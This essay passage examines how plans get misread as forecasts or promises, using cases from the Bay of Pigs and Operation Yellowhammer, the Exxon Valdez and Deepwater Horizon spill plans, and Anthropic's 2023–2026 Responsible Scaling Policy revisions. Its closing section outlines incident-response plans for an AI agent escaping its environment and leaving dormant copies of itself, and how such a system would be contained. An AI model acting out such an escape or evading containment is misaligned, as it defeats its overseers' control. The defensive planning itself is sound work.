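Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who opposed the landing, describes in *A Thousand Days* (1965) how this affected the discussion. On 11 March the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reminded Kennedy that they had a "disposal problem". If Kennedy called off the operation, he would have to bring the exiles to the United States, where they would tell everyone what they had been doing. Kennedy later told Schlesinger that if he had to get rid of the men, it was better to put them in Cuba, where they wanted to go.

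The problem was partly real. The exiles' anger would follow only if Kennedy cancelled, so it worked like the audience cost in the port example. Suppose he gave the landing a 0.3 chance of success, and valued success at 100 and failure at −60. The landing is then worth 30 − 42 = −12, so he should cancel if cancelling does him no harm. If the returning exiles would do him 15 points of harm, he should go ahead. Infiltrating them in small groups would be better still if it did him only 5 points of harm, but the CIA was no longer preparing such an operation.

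This arithmetic depends on the disposal problem disappearing once the brigade sailed, which would happen only if the landing succeeded. The landing failed within three days in April. Castro's forces captured nearly 1,200 of the roughly 1,400 men, and in December 1962 Kennedy's administration arranged their release in exchange for about $53 million worth of food and medicine. Nobody had to treat the 15 points for cancelling as fixed, either. An official assigned to find the exiles work, money or places in the American army might have brought that figure below 12.

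Kennedy also had little time. The Guatemalan president wanted the exiles gone by the end of April, the rainy season was coming, and the CIA expected Castro to receive Soviet jet fighters. Dulles's side could therefore present a delay as almost a cancellation.

Kennedy's next decisions give some support to Moltke's warning about improvising. He thought the original landing, near the town of Trinidad, was too conspicuous, and gave the CIA a few days to find a quieter alternative. The CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs. At Trinidad, defeated exiles might have escaped into nearby mountains and fought on as guerrillas, but the mountains were about eighty miles from the new beaches, across swamps. Kennedy seems not to have realised that he had given up this fallback. He also cut the air strikes that were meant to destroy Castro's planes. He felt free to change almost any part of the plan, but not to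 cancel it.

### Bound by a plan, or hiding behind one

Stephen Krasner, another American political scientist, objected in 1972 that accounts like Allison's excuse presidents too easily. A president appoints the heads of the organisations, decides which ones to listen to and can order new plans. If voters believe that routines determine policy, they have nobody to hold responsible for it.

The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply equally to everyone who cites a plan. A leader who is really bound has usually asked for another option, found that none could be ready in time, and perhaps had someone outside the planning staff check that answer. A leader who earlier turned down the chance to prepare an alternative, when doing so was still easy, cannot later treat its absence as bad luck, though a successor who inherits the gap can.

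By these standards, the deployment plan bound Wilhelm on 1 August more than it bound Moltke. Wilhelm asked for something different and lost the argument. Moltke had let the eastern plan lapse, wanted Germany to mobilise and distrusted the British offer, so the timetable required what he already thought right. His plan did not need a naval attack on the French coast, and he readily agreed when Wilhelm asked whether Germany could promise not to make one in return for British neutrality.

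Wilhelm still bears some of the responsibility. He had been Moltke's superior for eight years and could have insisted on keeping an eastern plan. He did not ask a railway officer that evening whether Moltke was right, and his order to the 16th Division shows that he could overrule the timetable.

A few days later the Kaiser was already using the plan as an excuse. On the evening of 5 August, when the first reports suggested that the attack on Liège had failed, he told Moltke that he had expected as much and that the move against Belgium had brought him war with England. When Moltke reported the next day that the city had fallen, the Kaiser kissed him.

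## Plans taken as forecasts or guarantees

In the summer of 2019 the British government was preparing to leave the European Union on 31 October, without a deal if it could not reach one. Civil servants had been planning for that possibility since June 2018 under the name Operation Yellowhammer. On 18 August *The Sunday Times* published a leaked copy of their planning assumptions, which opponents of the government took as an official forecast of what leaving without a deal would bring.

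### What the planners assumed

The UK Government's *Operation Yellowhammer* (2019), which Parliament forced ministers to publish on 11 September, gives its most detailed figures for lorries crossing the Channel to France. On the first day of a no-deal Brexit, 50% to 85% of them might not be ready for French customs. The unready lorries would fill the ports, and traffic could fall to 40% to 60% of its normal level within a day. The worst disruption might last three months, with lorries waiting up to two and a half days to cross. Three-quarters of Britain's medicines came by this route, and some had too short a shelf life to stockpile.

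The planners also expected protests to take up police time, and thought up to 282 foreign fishing boats might be in British waters illegally on the first day. They thought the government's arrangements for the Irish border would probably prove unsustainable. If queues in Kent blocked a major river crossing, London could have trouble getting fuel.

Morales and Hutton (2019) reported that the paper warned of food and fuel shortages. They were roughly right about fuel, since the planners thought drivers' behaviour could lead to local shortages. The planners also expected less choice of food and higher prices, and saw a risk of panic buying, but they wrote that the supply problems would "not cause an overall shortage of food in the UK".

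### Base case or worst case

Rosamund Urwin, the reporter who obtained the leak, noticed that the official version had a new heading. According to the Daily Dot, her copy was headed "BASE SCENARIO", while the government's was headed "HMG Reasonable Worst Case Planning Assumptions". The Herald reported a political opponent's complaint that the government appeared to have changed the title of an otherwise identical document.

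The UK Government denied that the plan had ever been a base case. Its *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019) explained that some versions had used "base scenario" for the fixed starting points, such as the date of departure, on which officials then built the worst-case assumptions. Britain's public spending watchdog had written in March, five months before the leak, that departments were working to a reasonable worst case, which is good evidence that ministers did not invent the description to calm people down. But the critics were right about the heading, and newspaper readers had only the leaked pages, not the separate explainer in which officials had defined a reasonable worst case.

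The labels "base case" and "reasonable worst case" would lead a reader to very different estimates. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of leaving without a deal. "Base case" usually means the outcome that planners regard as central, so she might expect disruption at least this bad half the time if there is no deal, which gives an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. A reasonable worst case is, in the explainer's words, "the worst plausible, not most likely" form of the risk. The government gave no figure for this, but if we assume it means one time in ten, the overall probability is 3%. Even a 3% chance might justify a hospital storing extra medicine, but a voter deciding whether to risk leaving without a deal would want to know which number was closer.

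Some ministers made the opposite mistake and dismissed the plans. The New European reported that Michael Gove, who ran no-deal planning, had called the leaked plans old and an absolute worst case. The published version was dated 2 August, nine days after Boris Johnson became prime minister, although the government said that most of its assumptions came from his predecessor's time. Outcomes worse than a reasonable worst case are also possible. Officials described a similar paper the following year as "not an extreme or absolute worst case scenario", according to The Spectator's *Inside the no-deal reasonable worst case scenario*.

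Neither label fits everything on the list. French customs checks were close to certain if there was no deal. The fall in traffic to 40% was a worst case, and it also assumed that nobody had acted to prevent it. More reassuringly, the planners assumed that Britain would have all the electricity and gas it needed. Someone who treated the whole paper as a worst case might have dismissed the customs checks along with the traffic jams.

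Britain left with an agreement in January 2020, so events never tested the plan's assumptions. Even a no-deal exit might not have settled the argument. If the lorries had kept moving, critics could have called the plan alarmist, even if the preparations had kept them moving.

### Not planning, for fear of a leak

Three years earlier, ministers had avoided this kind of trouble by not writing a plan. Before the June 2016 referendum on whether Britain should stay in the EU, David Cameron, the prime minister, who wanted to stay, barred the civil service from contingency planning for a vote to leave. He exempted the Treasury and the Bank of England, which prepared for turmoil in the financial markets.

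The ban was largely about how people would read a leaked plan. The foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, told MPs that if departments had studied the consequences of leaving and their work had become public, people would have seen it as "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign", as Foster (2016) reported in *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*. He thought voters would see the plan as an attempt to scare them. Cameron feared that Leave campaigners would use a leaked plan to argue that the government expected to lose, and that voters would take it as a forecast, according to Global Government Forum's *UK cabinet secretaries defend pre-vote Brexit planning* (2016).

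Both fears were reasonable, but an earlier government had planned for withdrawal in similar circumstances, before Britain's 1975 vote on the same question. Aqui (2019), in *Contingency Planning*, found that officials prepared for over a year, even though polls consistently showed a lead for staying in. Crispin Blunt, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, also reminded Hammond that civil servants prepare substantially for different election results and that "None of that stuff ever leaks."

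The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) was the fullest parliamentary criticism of the ban. The MPs found "no adequate reason" for refusing to prepare for both outcomes, and recommended that civil servants prepare for both before any future referendum. They also thought preparation would have removed the need for Cameron to resign, which is doubtful, since he had led the losing side.

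Officials did some work anyway. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, described an away-day in the last four weeks of the campaign where his senior team discussed what they would face after a Leave vote, including whether to create a separate trade department. He did not think Cameron knew about it. Heywood would not call this contingency planning, because there was no agreed version of Brexit to plan for and he had not spoken to the Leave campaign. He doubted he could usefully have done much more.

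Oliver Letwin, the minister who ran the first Brexit unit after the vote, defended the ban on similar grounds. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016), he argued that only Cameron's successor could choose a negotiating strategy. But he described the unit's plans for the summer as assembling a team, collecting detailed facts about tariffs and writing papers that set out options without recommending any. Officials could have done most of that in the spring, because none of it depended on who was prime minister.

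The ban therefore delayed the work by some months. Foster's *Brexit* (2016) quotes the Foreign Affairs Committee, which called the ban "gross negligence" and said it had increased uncertainty in Britain and among its international partners. Lasting damage is harder to show. The government did not formally begin withdrawal until March 2017, so it had time to catch up, and many of its later difficulties came from disagreement about what kind of exit it wanted.

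Ministers may have given too much weight to the danger of misreading because a leak would have hurt them most, while the whole country had to live with the lack of preparation. Regulation Tomorrow (2017) reports that in March 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee warned that making the same mistake over leaving without a deal would be "a serious dereliction of duty". Yellowhammer began fifteen months later. People misread it in the way Cameron had feared, but this time the government had a plan.

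### When a capacity is not a guarantee

People can also take a figure in a plan as a guarantee of what the plan's owner will achieve. On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Alyeska, the oil companies' joint venture that ran the local terminal, had a state-approved plan for such accidents. The plan included a scenario for a spill of 8.4 million gallons, which its writers thought highly unlikely. They assumed crews would recover about half of that oil from the water.

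Alyeska's equipment was supposed to reach a spill within five hours. The first barge took about fourteen because it was awaiting repairs and workers had to load it first. Federal scientists later estimated that clean-up crews had recovered about 14% of the oil.

Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required the rules in the Coast Guard's *Vessel Response Plans* (1996). Shipowners must arrange in advance for equipment that could deal with a spill. For ships other than tankers, the Code of Federal Regulations sets arrival times of 12 hours in a busy port, 18 hours on the Great Lakes and 24 hours elsewhere. These times are counted from the discovery of the spill, while the defence ministry's "ten days" had no stated starting point.

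The arrival times for spill response equipment are planning standards. An owner meets them by arranging for suitable equipment on stated assumptions, whereas a performance standard would require the owner to achieve the result in a real spill. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, "The specific criteria for response resources and their arrival times are not performance standards." The assumptions may not hold during a spill, but an owner who has contracted for enough boats has still met the planning standard even if a storm keeps them in harbour.

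Regulators can check some of a plan's assumptions beforehand. Booms, the floating barriers that contain oil, must work in waves of a listed height, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets the Coast Guard require tests if the owner has no acceptable proof. A boom that passes may still fail in higher waves. Requiring a guaranteed result would punish owners for bad weather, but under planning standards an owner can comply by listing equipment that would collect little oil.

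An oil company still owes something to people living on the coast after a spill. The Oil Pollution Act makes those responsible liable for clean-up costs and damage, whether or not they followed their plans. A law can also require an organisation to follow its own plan, as California does with the safety frameworks of large AI developers, but following a plan does not guarantee that it will work.

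### BP's 491,721 barrels a day

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon*, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers. Oil escaped from the well for 87 days. BP's response plan for the region, which the Interior Department had approved, listed enough equipment to recover 491,721 barrels a day. The well released about 62,000 barrels a day at its peak, roughly an eighth of that amount.

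Government scientists later estimated that skimmers, which collect oil from the surface, had recovered about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that escaped, or about 147,000 barrels. The equipment in BP's plan could supposedly have collected that much in seven hours.

Much of this gap comes from how planners calculated capacity. Under federal rules they started from the maker's figure for how much a skimmer could pump, then took 20% of it to allow for darkness, waves and thick oil:

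daily recovery capacity = barrels pumped per hour × 24 × 0.2

A skimmer that can pump 1,000 barrels an hour therefore counts as 4,800 barrels a day. But the formula leaves out how much oil the skimmer can reach. Suppose it clears a path 20 metres wide at half a metre a second, through a slick a tenth of a millimetre thick. It would then encounter 0.001 cubic metres of oil a second, or about 23 barrels an hour. In twelve hours of daylight it could collect at most about 270 barrels, less than 6% of its official capacity. A more powerful pump would not increase that amount.

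In July 2010 *The Washington Post* reported that the recovery effort had fallen far short of BP's "promises". Strictly, the plan described equipment that BP could call on. Some of the shortfall also had other causes, since the oil rose through a mile of water, and crews burned some of it and sprayed chemicals to break up more. But few readers would have known about the formula, and a figure given to the last barrel looks like a measurement.

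### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations write some plans mainly to persuade the public that a danger is under control. He calls these plans "fantasy documents". He studied plans for large oil spills (including Alyeska's), for civil defence in a nuclear war, and for evacuation after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know what would work, but the organisations still needed plans because regulators or the public would not otherwise accept the risk.

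Planners made these plans believable by comparing the event to something familiar. For example, they might treat a huge spill at sea as a larger version of the small ones crews had cleaned up in harbour. Clarke thinks planners can come to believe their own plans, and he does not claim that they were all lying.

BP's plan, written a decade after his book, supports his argument. It listed walruses among the wildlife to protect in the Gulf of Mexico, where there are none, and named as an expert contact a turtle specialist who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, lawmakers pointed out that other large oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses. Anyone who expected to use the plan would probably have noticed these mistakes. They are clearer evidence of carelessness than of an intention to deceive, but regulators had still approved the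 plan.

Yellowhammer was almost the opposite of a fantasy document. It listed things that could go wrong, and ministers tried to keep it from the public. Clarke's argument therefore applies best to plans that an organisation must show someone before it may do something dangerous. He also chose plans that had failed or nobody could test, so his book cannot show how common fantasy documents are.

Defenders of planning answer that the work can be valuable even if the plan fails. New York City's emergency operations centre was beside the twin towers, in a building that collapsed on the afternoon of 11 September 2001. Within days, officials set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier where they had been about to hold a bioterrorism exercise. The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf attributed this recovery partly to earlier exercises and to the working relationships between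 agencies. Heywood made a more modest claim about the 2016 discussions, telling the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that such work was bound to be fairly generic but was useful for "getting yourself into a mindset".

This is a good defence of planning when the people who must respond have helped write the plan or rehearsed it. It applies much less to BP, which had a contractor write its plan, or to Alyeska, which had disbanded its full-time spill team in the early 1980s. It also can't justify an inflated figure, because a skimmer crew may learn a lot from an exercise and still collect only 270 barrels a day.

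If Clarke is right, the planners invited people to mistake these plans for guarantees. Under Scanlon's principle about false expectations, by which Britain had some responsibility for the exposed French coast in 1914, the planners would then have a duty to correct the mistake. A disclaimer in the federal code is little help to a Louisiana shrimp fisherman who has never read it. BP could, for example, have printed an estimate of how much oil its skimmers would collect on an ordinary day next to its figure of 491,721 barrels.

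## Was Anthropic's scaling policy a plan or a promise?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out the safety measures the company would need before building or releasing more dangerous models, and committed it to pausing if it did not have them. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic issued a new version that dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise, while its defenders said it had revised a plan, as it had always reserved the right to do.

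The answer affects more than Anthropic, because other developers copied its policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also built on these frameworks.

### The pause and its ways out

Anthropic based the policy on AI Safety Levels. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, would need level 3 protections against misuse and theft. In the 2023 text, the company wrote that following this scheme meant that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or to hold back new ones, if it became able to build models faster than it could protect them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the sentence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), along with an employee's remark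 that it was in large bold type on the second page.

Anthropic said it could amend the policy, as even its critics agree. It could also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the example of a rival so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help to stop it.

In October 2024 Anthropic broadened an emergency exception in its scaling policy. If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing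 catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the first page would have seen an unconditional pledge.

Anthropic had already dropped a smaller commitment by then. In 2023 it had committed to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In March 2025 it decided not to keep a commitment of this kind, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). The policy's main history page did not mention the dropped commitment, but a marked-up copy linked from it did. Anyone following closely in 2025 therefore had some warning of how the company treated its commitments.

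### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic (2026) described the policy as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the new version. In the policy itself, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

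Two new kinds of document replaced the general pause. Frontier Safety Roadmaps list the company's safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it has gone ahead with them.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix. They cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which roughly means models that could replace its own researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The table shows what each version required if Anthropic had such a model and could not yet show that it was safe.

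| Situation | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close | Pause | Pause | Delay while the company has a significant lead |
| A rival is close and has weaker safeguards | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Pause, or lower the safeguards | The company decides |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until it matches them |

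Anthropic expects to be in the situation described in the middle row, where its default has reversed. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it did not promise to do so. Anthropic (2026) described this addition as a clarification in its log of changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, appears to be the latest version.

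Some coverage made the change sound firmer than it was. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The company had dropped its promise to pause in that situation but had not decided to continue development.

### Did the text make a promise?

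The two best-known critics argue that Anthropic made a promise and should answer for breaking it, even if it had good reasons. They complain that the company used the word "commit", its employees described the policy as binding, and people relied on it. Neither says that Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit in the AI safety community, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

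Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, disputes this. He was not at Anthropic when it wrote the original policy, though he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He always saw the original policy as a first version, and thinks people should expect a new way of managing risk to change dramatically. He thinks the policy was meant to build agreement that developers should pause under certain conditions, and so lead to regulation. In earlier writing on if-then commitments, he had also suggested that companies include escape clauses for when a less careful rival was close to overtaking them.

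The critics are right about the word "commit." When Anthropic printed "we commit to pause" in bold, it told readers more than that it currently planned to pause. But it had also told them that it could amend the policy, and neither side has quoted any text that limits how far an amendment could go.

The critics answer that readers expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause. Anthropic's own description of its 2024 revision supports them. In the changelog, the company wrote that the new approach was more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Readers therefore had good reason to think that the pause would stay even if the details around it changed.

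Anthropic did not use the escape clause either. It wrote in version 3 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen", and it amended the policy to drop the commitment before that happened. Williams and Freund, who had never thought an actual pause likely, correctly point out that the escape clause made all the old commitments conditional in principle. But a company that uses an escape clause has to claim that the stated condition has been met, which outsiders can dispute, while a company that amends its policy has to show only that it followed its own procedure.

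### What employees said

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. The conversations were private, so outsiders have only his account of them.

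Soon after the policy came out, a critic publicly complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would actually pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear, and that the critic could not have read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said people had misused this reply. He said he had been rebutting the claim that the policy didn't specify the conditions for pausing, and had not said that the company would never change them. He added that he had always believed such policies would work mainly by turning into regulation. Since that now looked unlikely, he thought people should put less faith in them.

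Hubinger correctly answered the question he was asked. But the critic wanted to know when Anthropic would stop, and Hubinger didn't mention that the company's leaders would still have to want to stop when the time came. His phrase "commits to pausing" also made it harder for a reader to guess this condition. Grey's reply to Jowett in 1911 was accurate but incomplete in much the same way.

Karnofsky accepts part of this. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund, who view the new policy more favourably than the critics do, also conclude that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

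Employees described the policy differently. Habryka says Karnofsky had been clear with him for years that the commitment was weaker than others claimed, though another participant in the debate thought Karnofsky's published writing suggested otherwise. A listener who heard three enthusiastic researchers could have mistaken their view for the company's, as the Allied governments mistook Motono's view for Japan's in 1918. However, Anthropic's leaders were better placed than Japan's to know what outsiders believed, because the argument was public and their own staff were part of it.

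### Who relied on the pause

Karnofsky's strongest point is that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what, and of who had made important plans because of it. Most of the discussion kept returning to Hubinger's comment.

None of the critics' examples shows a particular person relying on the pause. Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's, recalled employees justifying their work at a company in the AI race by saying that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, but they told him this in 2022, before the policy existed. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause, but named no one. Habryka estimated that around 60% of the talent and money in AI safety had gone into plans that depended on commitments of this kind, including those of groups that test models for dangerous capabilities. Another participant thought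 he was exaggerating, and believed that two of the main testing groups had moved away from such plans at least a year earlier. A member of one of those groups said its broad aims had stayed much the same.

There is indirect evidence that people do act on such policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has recruited thousands of people and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for (Amodei, 2026). He doesn't say how many had the pause in mind. Some of the loudest critics clearly did not rely on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, said he had never believed in the policy at all, so although he can claim he was right, he can't claim he was let down.

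Some people therefore probably relied on the pause, but nobody has shown how many did or what they lost by doing so. This missing evidence does little for Anthropic's defense if Scanlon is right that a deliberate assurance can bind without proof of loss. It matters more if, as MacCormick thinks, promises bind because people rely on them.

On the evidence so far, Anthropic made a conditional promise, reserved the right to amend it, and then amended the part it had encouraged people to think was permanent. The old policy was more than a plan because of what the company wrote and allowed its staff to say, but it wasn't an unbreakable promise because it had an amendment clause, which the critics had read.

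### Can a commitment bind a company that can rewrite it?

A policy like this one can still influence its author, but only up to a point. Suppose that pausing would cost a company 50 units, that openly violating its policy would cost 30 in lost trust, and that amending the policy first would cost 10. The company will amend it. If the pause would cost only 8, the company will pause. In general, a company that looks only at these costs will keep its commitment if

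cost of keeping it < the smaller of (cost of violating it, cost of amending it)

The right to amend therefore limits how firmly a company can bind itself. However angry people would be about a violation, the commitment is no stronger than the company's least damaging way out of it.

Anthropic's experience roughly fits this. It built the level 3 safeguards, which took a lot of work, and it says the policy forced different parts of the company to prioritize them. Pausing for months while rivals continued would have been much harder. In its log of changes for 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it issued version 3.0. The timing suggests that the commitments were about to become harder to keep. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was escaping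 an imminent obligation, because crossing the threshold would have required the company to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risks, and would not by itself have required a pause.

When a commitment will be hard to keep, that can also bias the decision about whether it has been triggered. Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, which Williams and Freund note gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing. They thought the company had three choices: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last because they thought the second would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Their view of the revision was rather negative at first but became more positive, mainly because of the Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

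Anthropic could have made the policy harder to amend. Under the current rules, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. France, by contrast, had twenty months to respond to Grey's letter. If Anthropic could weaken a safeguard only after six months' notice, or only with the trust's consent, its commitment would be more binding.

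Law could do the same, but Anthropic has kept the scaling policy largely separate from its legal duties. It wrote another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet those duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained in October 2026 that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally.

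### The policy as a costly signal

In October 2023, a month after the first policy appeared, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They applied to AI the four mechanisms Quek distinguished: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. They counted public commitments to test AI models as a way of tying hands. They also thought Anthropic had sent a costly signal by holding back an early version of Claude while other companies rushed to follow ChatGPT. Toner was then on the board of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT.

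Holding back Claude was a different kind of signal from promising to pause. By holding it back, Anthropic gave up early sales that no later amendment to its policy could recover. The promise would hurt Anthropic only if the company later broke it, and the company could reduce that harm by rewriting the promise first.

Anthropic has already paid most of the cost of the level 3 safeguards. They are good evidence that it was willing to spend that much on safety, but they don't show what it would do if the next set cost ten times more.

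Version 3 relies more on installment costs. Anthropic has to keep producing Risk Reports, and it published one in February and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. Quek found that installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high. A long report must take a lot of staff time to write, but that is a small expense for a company with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Admitting to serious risks may cost the company more. Publishing a finding that the risks were unacceptable would be expensive, and Anthropic has undertaken to say when it thinks its models pose significant risks.

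The work on the roadmap is the closest thing to a reducible cost. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months before its target date. The company recovers some of the money it spent on this work if it keeps guarding its models, and wastes it if it drops the safeguards. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, so outsiders learn less from this spending than from a cost that someone else had checked.

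Mowshowitz concluded in a second post that version 3 was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This goes slightly too far, because Anthropic still writes that it commits to publishing the reports, protecting employees who raise concerns and delaying in the situations covered by the appendix. He is right that Anthropic can rewrite all of these, but it could also rewrite the pause, which he treats as a promise.

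### What the revision cost Anthropic

Investors don't seem to have punished the company. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion twelve days before it issued version 3.0, and at $965 billion in late May. Even without the $65 billion that the later investors put in, its value was about 2.4 times the earlier figure. It might have risen further if the company had kept the pause, but this seems unlikely, since investors would have lost money in a pause and may well have been glad that the company dropped it.

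The people the pause was meant to reassure did react. Williams and Freund reported that some had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and Calvin still listed version 3.0 among his complaints eight months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered him at length, listing sacrifices he said the company had made, including delaying one of its models. Amodei probably thinks the company's reputation for safety is worth defending, since he took the trouble to reply in such detail.

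It is harder to say whether the lost trust has changed anything else. A fall in applications from safety researchers would be an audience cost, since Amodei says they choose the company for its practices. No figures on hiring or resignations before and after the revision appear to be public. The evidence is consistent with the revision having damaged Anthropic's reputation but done the company much less harm than a long pause would have, as one would expect given that the company chose to amend its commitment.

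### The threshold in November 2026

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay soon came closer to applying. In the autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026). On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an analysis based on the company's internal data. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought this meant the company had already crossed the threshold.

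Anthropic seems to have agreed within days. By 10 November it had changed "may imminently meet" to "has met" in its prospectus, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other reports. The company deserves credit for this, because it had narrowed the definition of the threshold in July and could have argued for longer that the threshold had not been crossed.

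Under version 2, crossing this kind of threshold would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards, or to pause until it had them, unless it used the clause about rivals. Under version 3, crossing it makes a model "highly capable", and the appendix applies. But Anthropic has to delay because of its lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, and Anthropic judges the evidence. With OpenAI competing so closely, Anthropic could easily conclude that it has no such evidence.

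At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants governments to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless.

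Anthropic can't recover the time it loses by delaying training, even if it later amends the policy. The waiting period is a weaker signal because Anthropic can end it at any time. But Amodei described it as an experiment, so anyone who reads it as a permanent promise will have less excuse than readers had in 2023.

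## Could AI developers' incident-response plans be misread?

Besides policies on when to build or release a model, AI developers have plans for what to do when something goes wrong, such as a thief copying a model or an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. No published study appears to have measured how people read these incident-response plans. The argument that people could misread them therefore rests on analogy with war plans and oil-spill plans, and on a few press reports.

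### What the plans contain

Computer-security teams have long planned for incidents in stages, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts these stages to an AI system operating outside anyone's control. People first detect the problem and check that it is real. They then contain the system by cutting it off from the data centres, networks and electricity it needs. They have to remove the threat before lifting those restrictions, because a hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere. The last stage is recovery.

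Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for containing AI accidents, such as several agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. Engineers set up these safeguards in advance, and they act automatically, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Against a system that is deliberately resisting control, he recommends escalating measures that somebody has to authorise. A reader who thinks a circuit-breaker leaves leaders no choice is right, at least for the first few minutes, but an escalating measure remains optional until the responsible person approves it.

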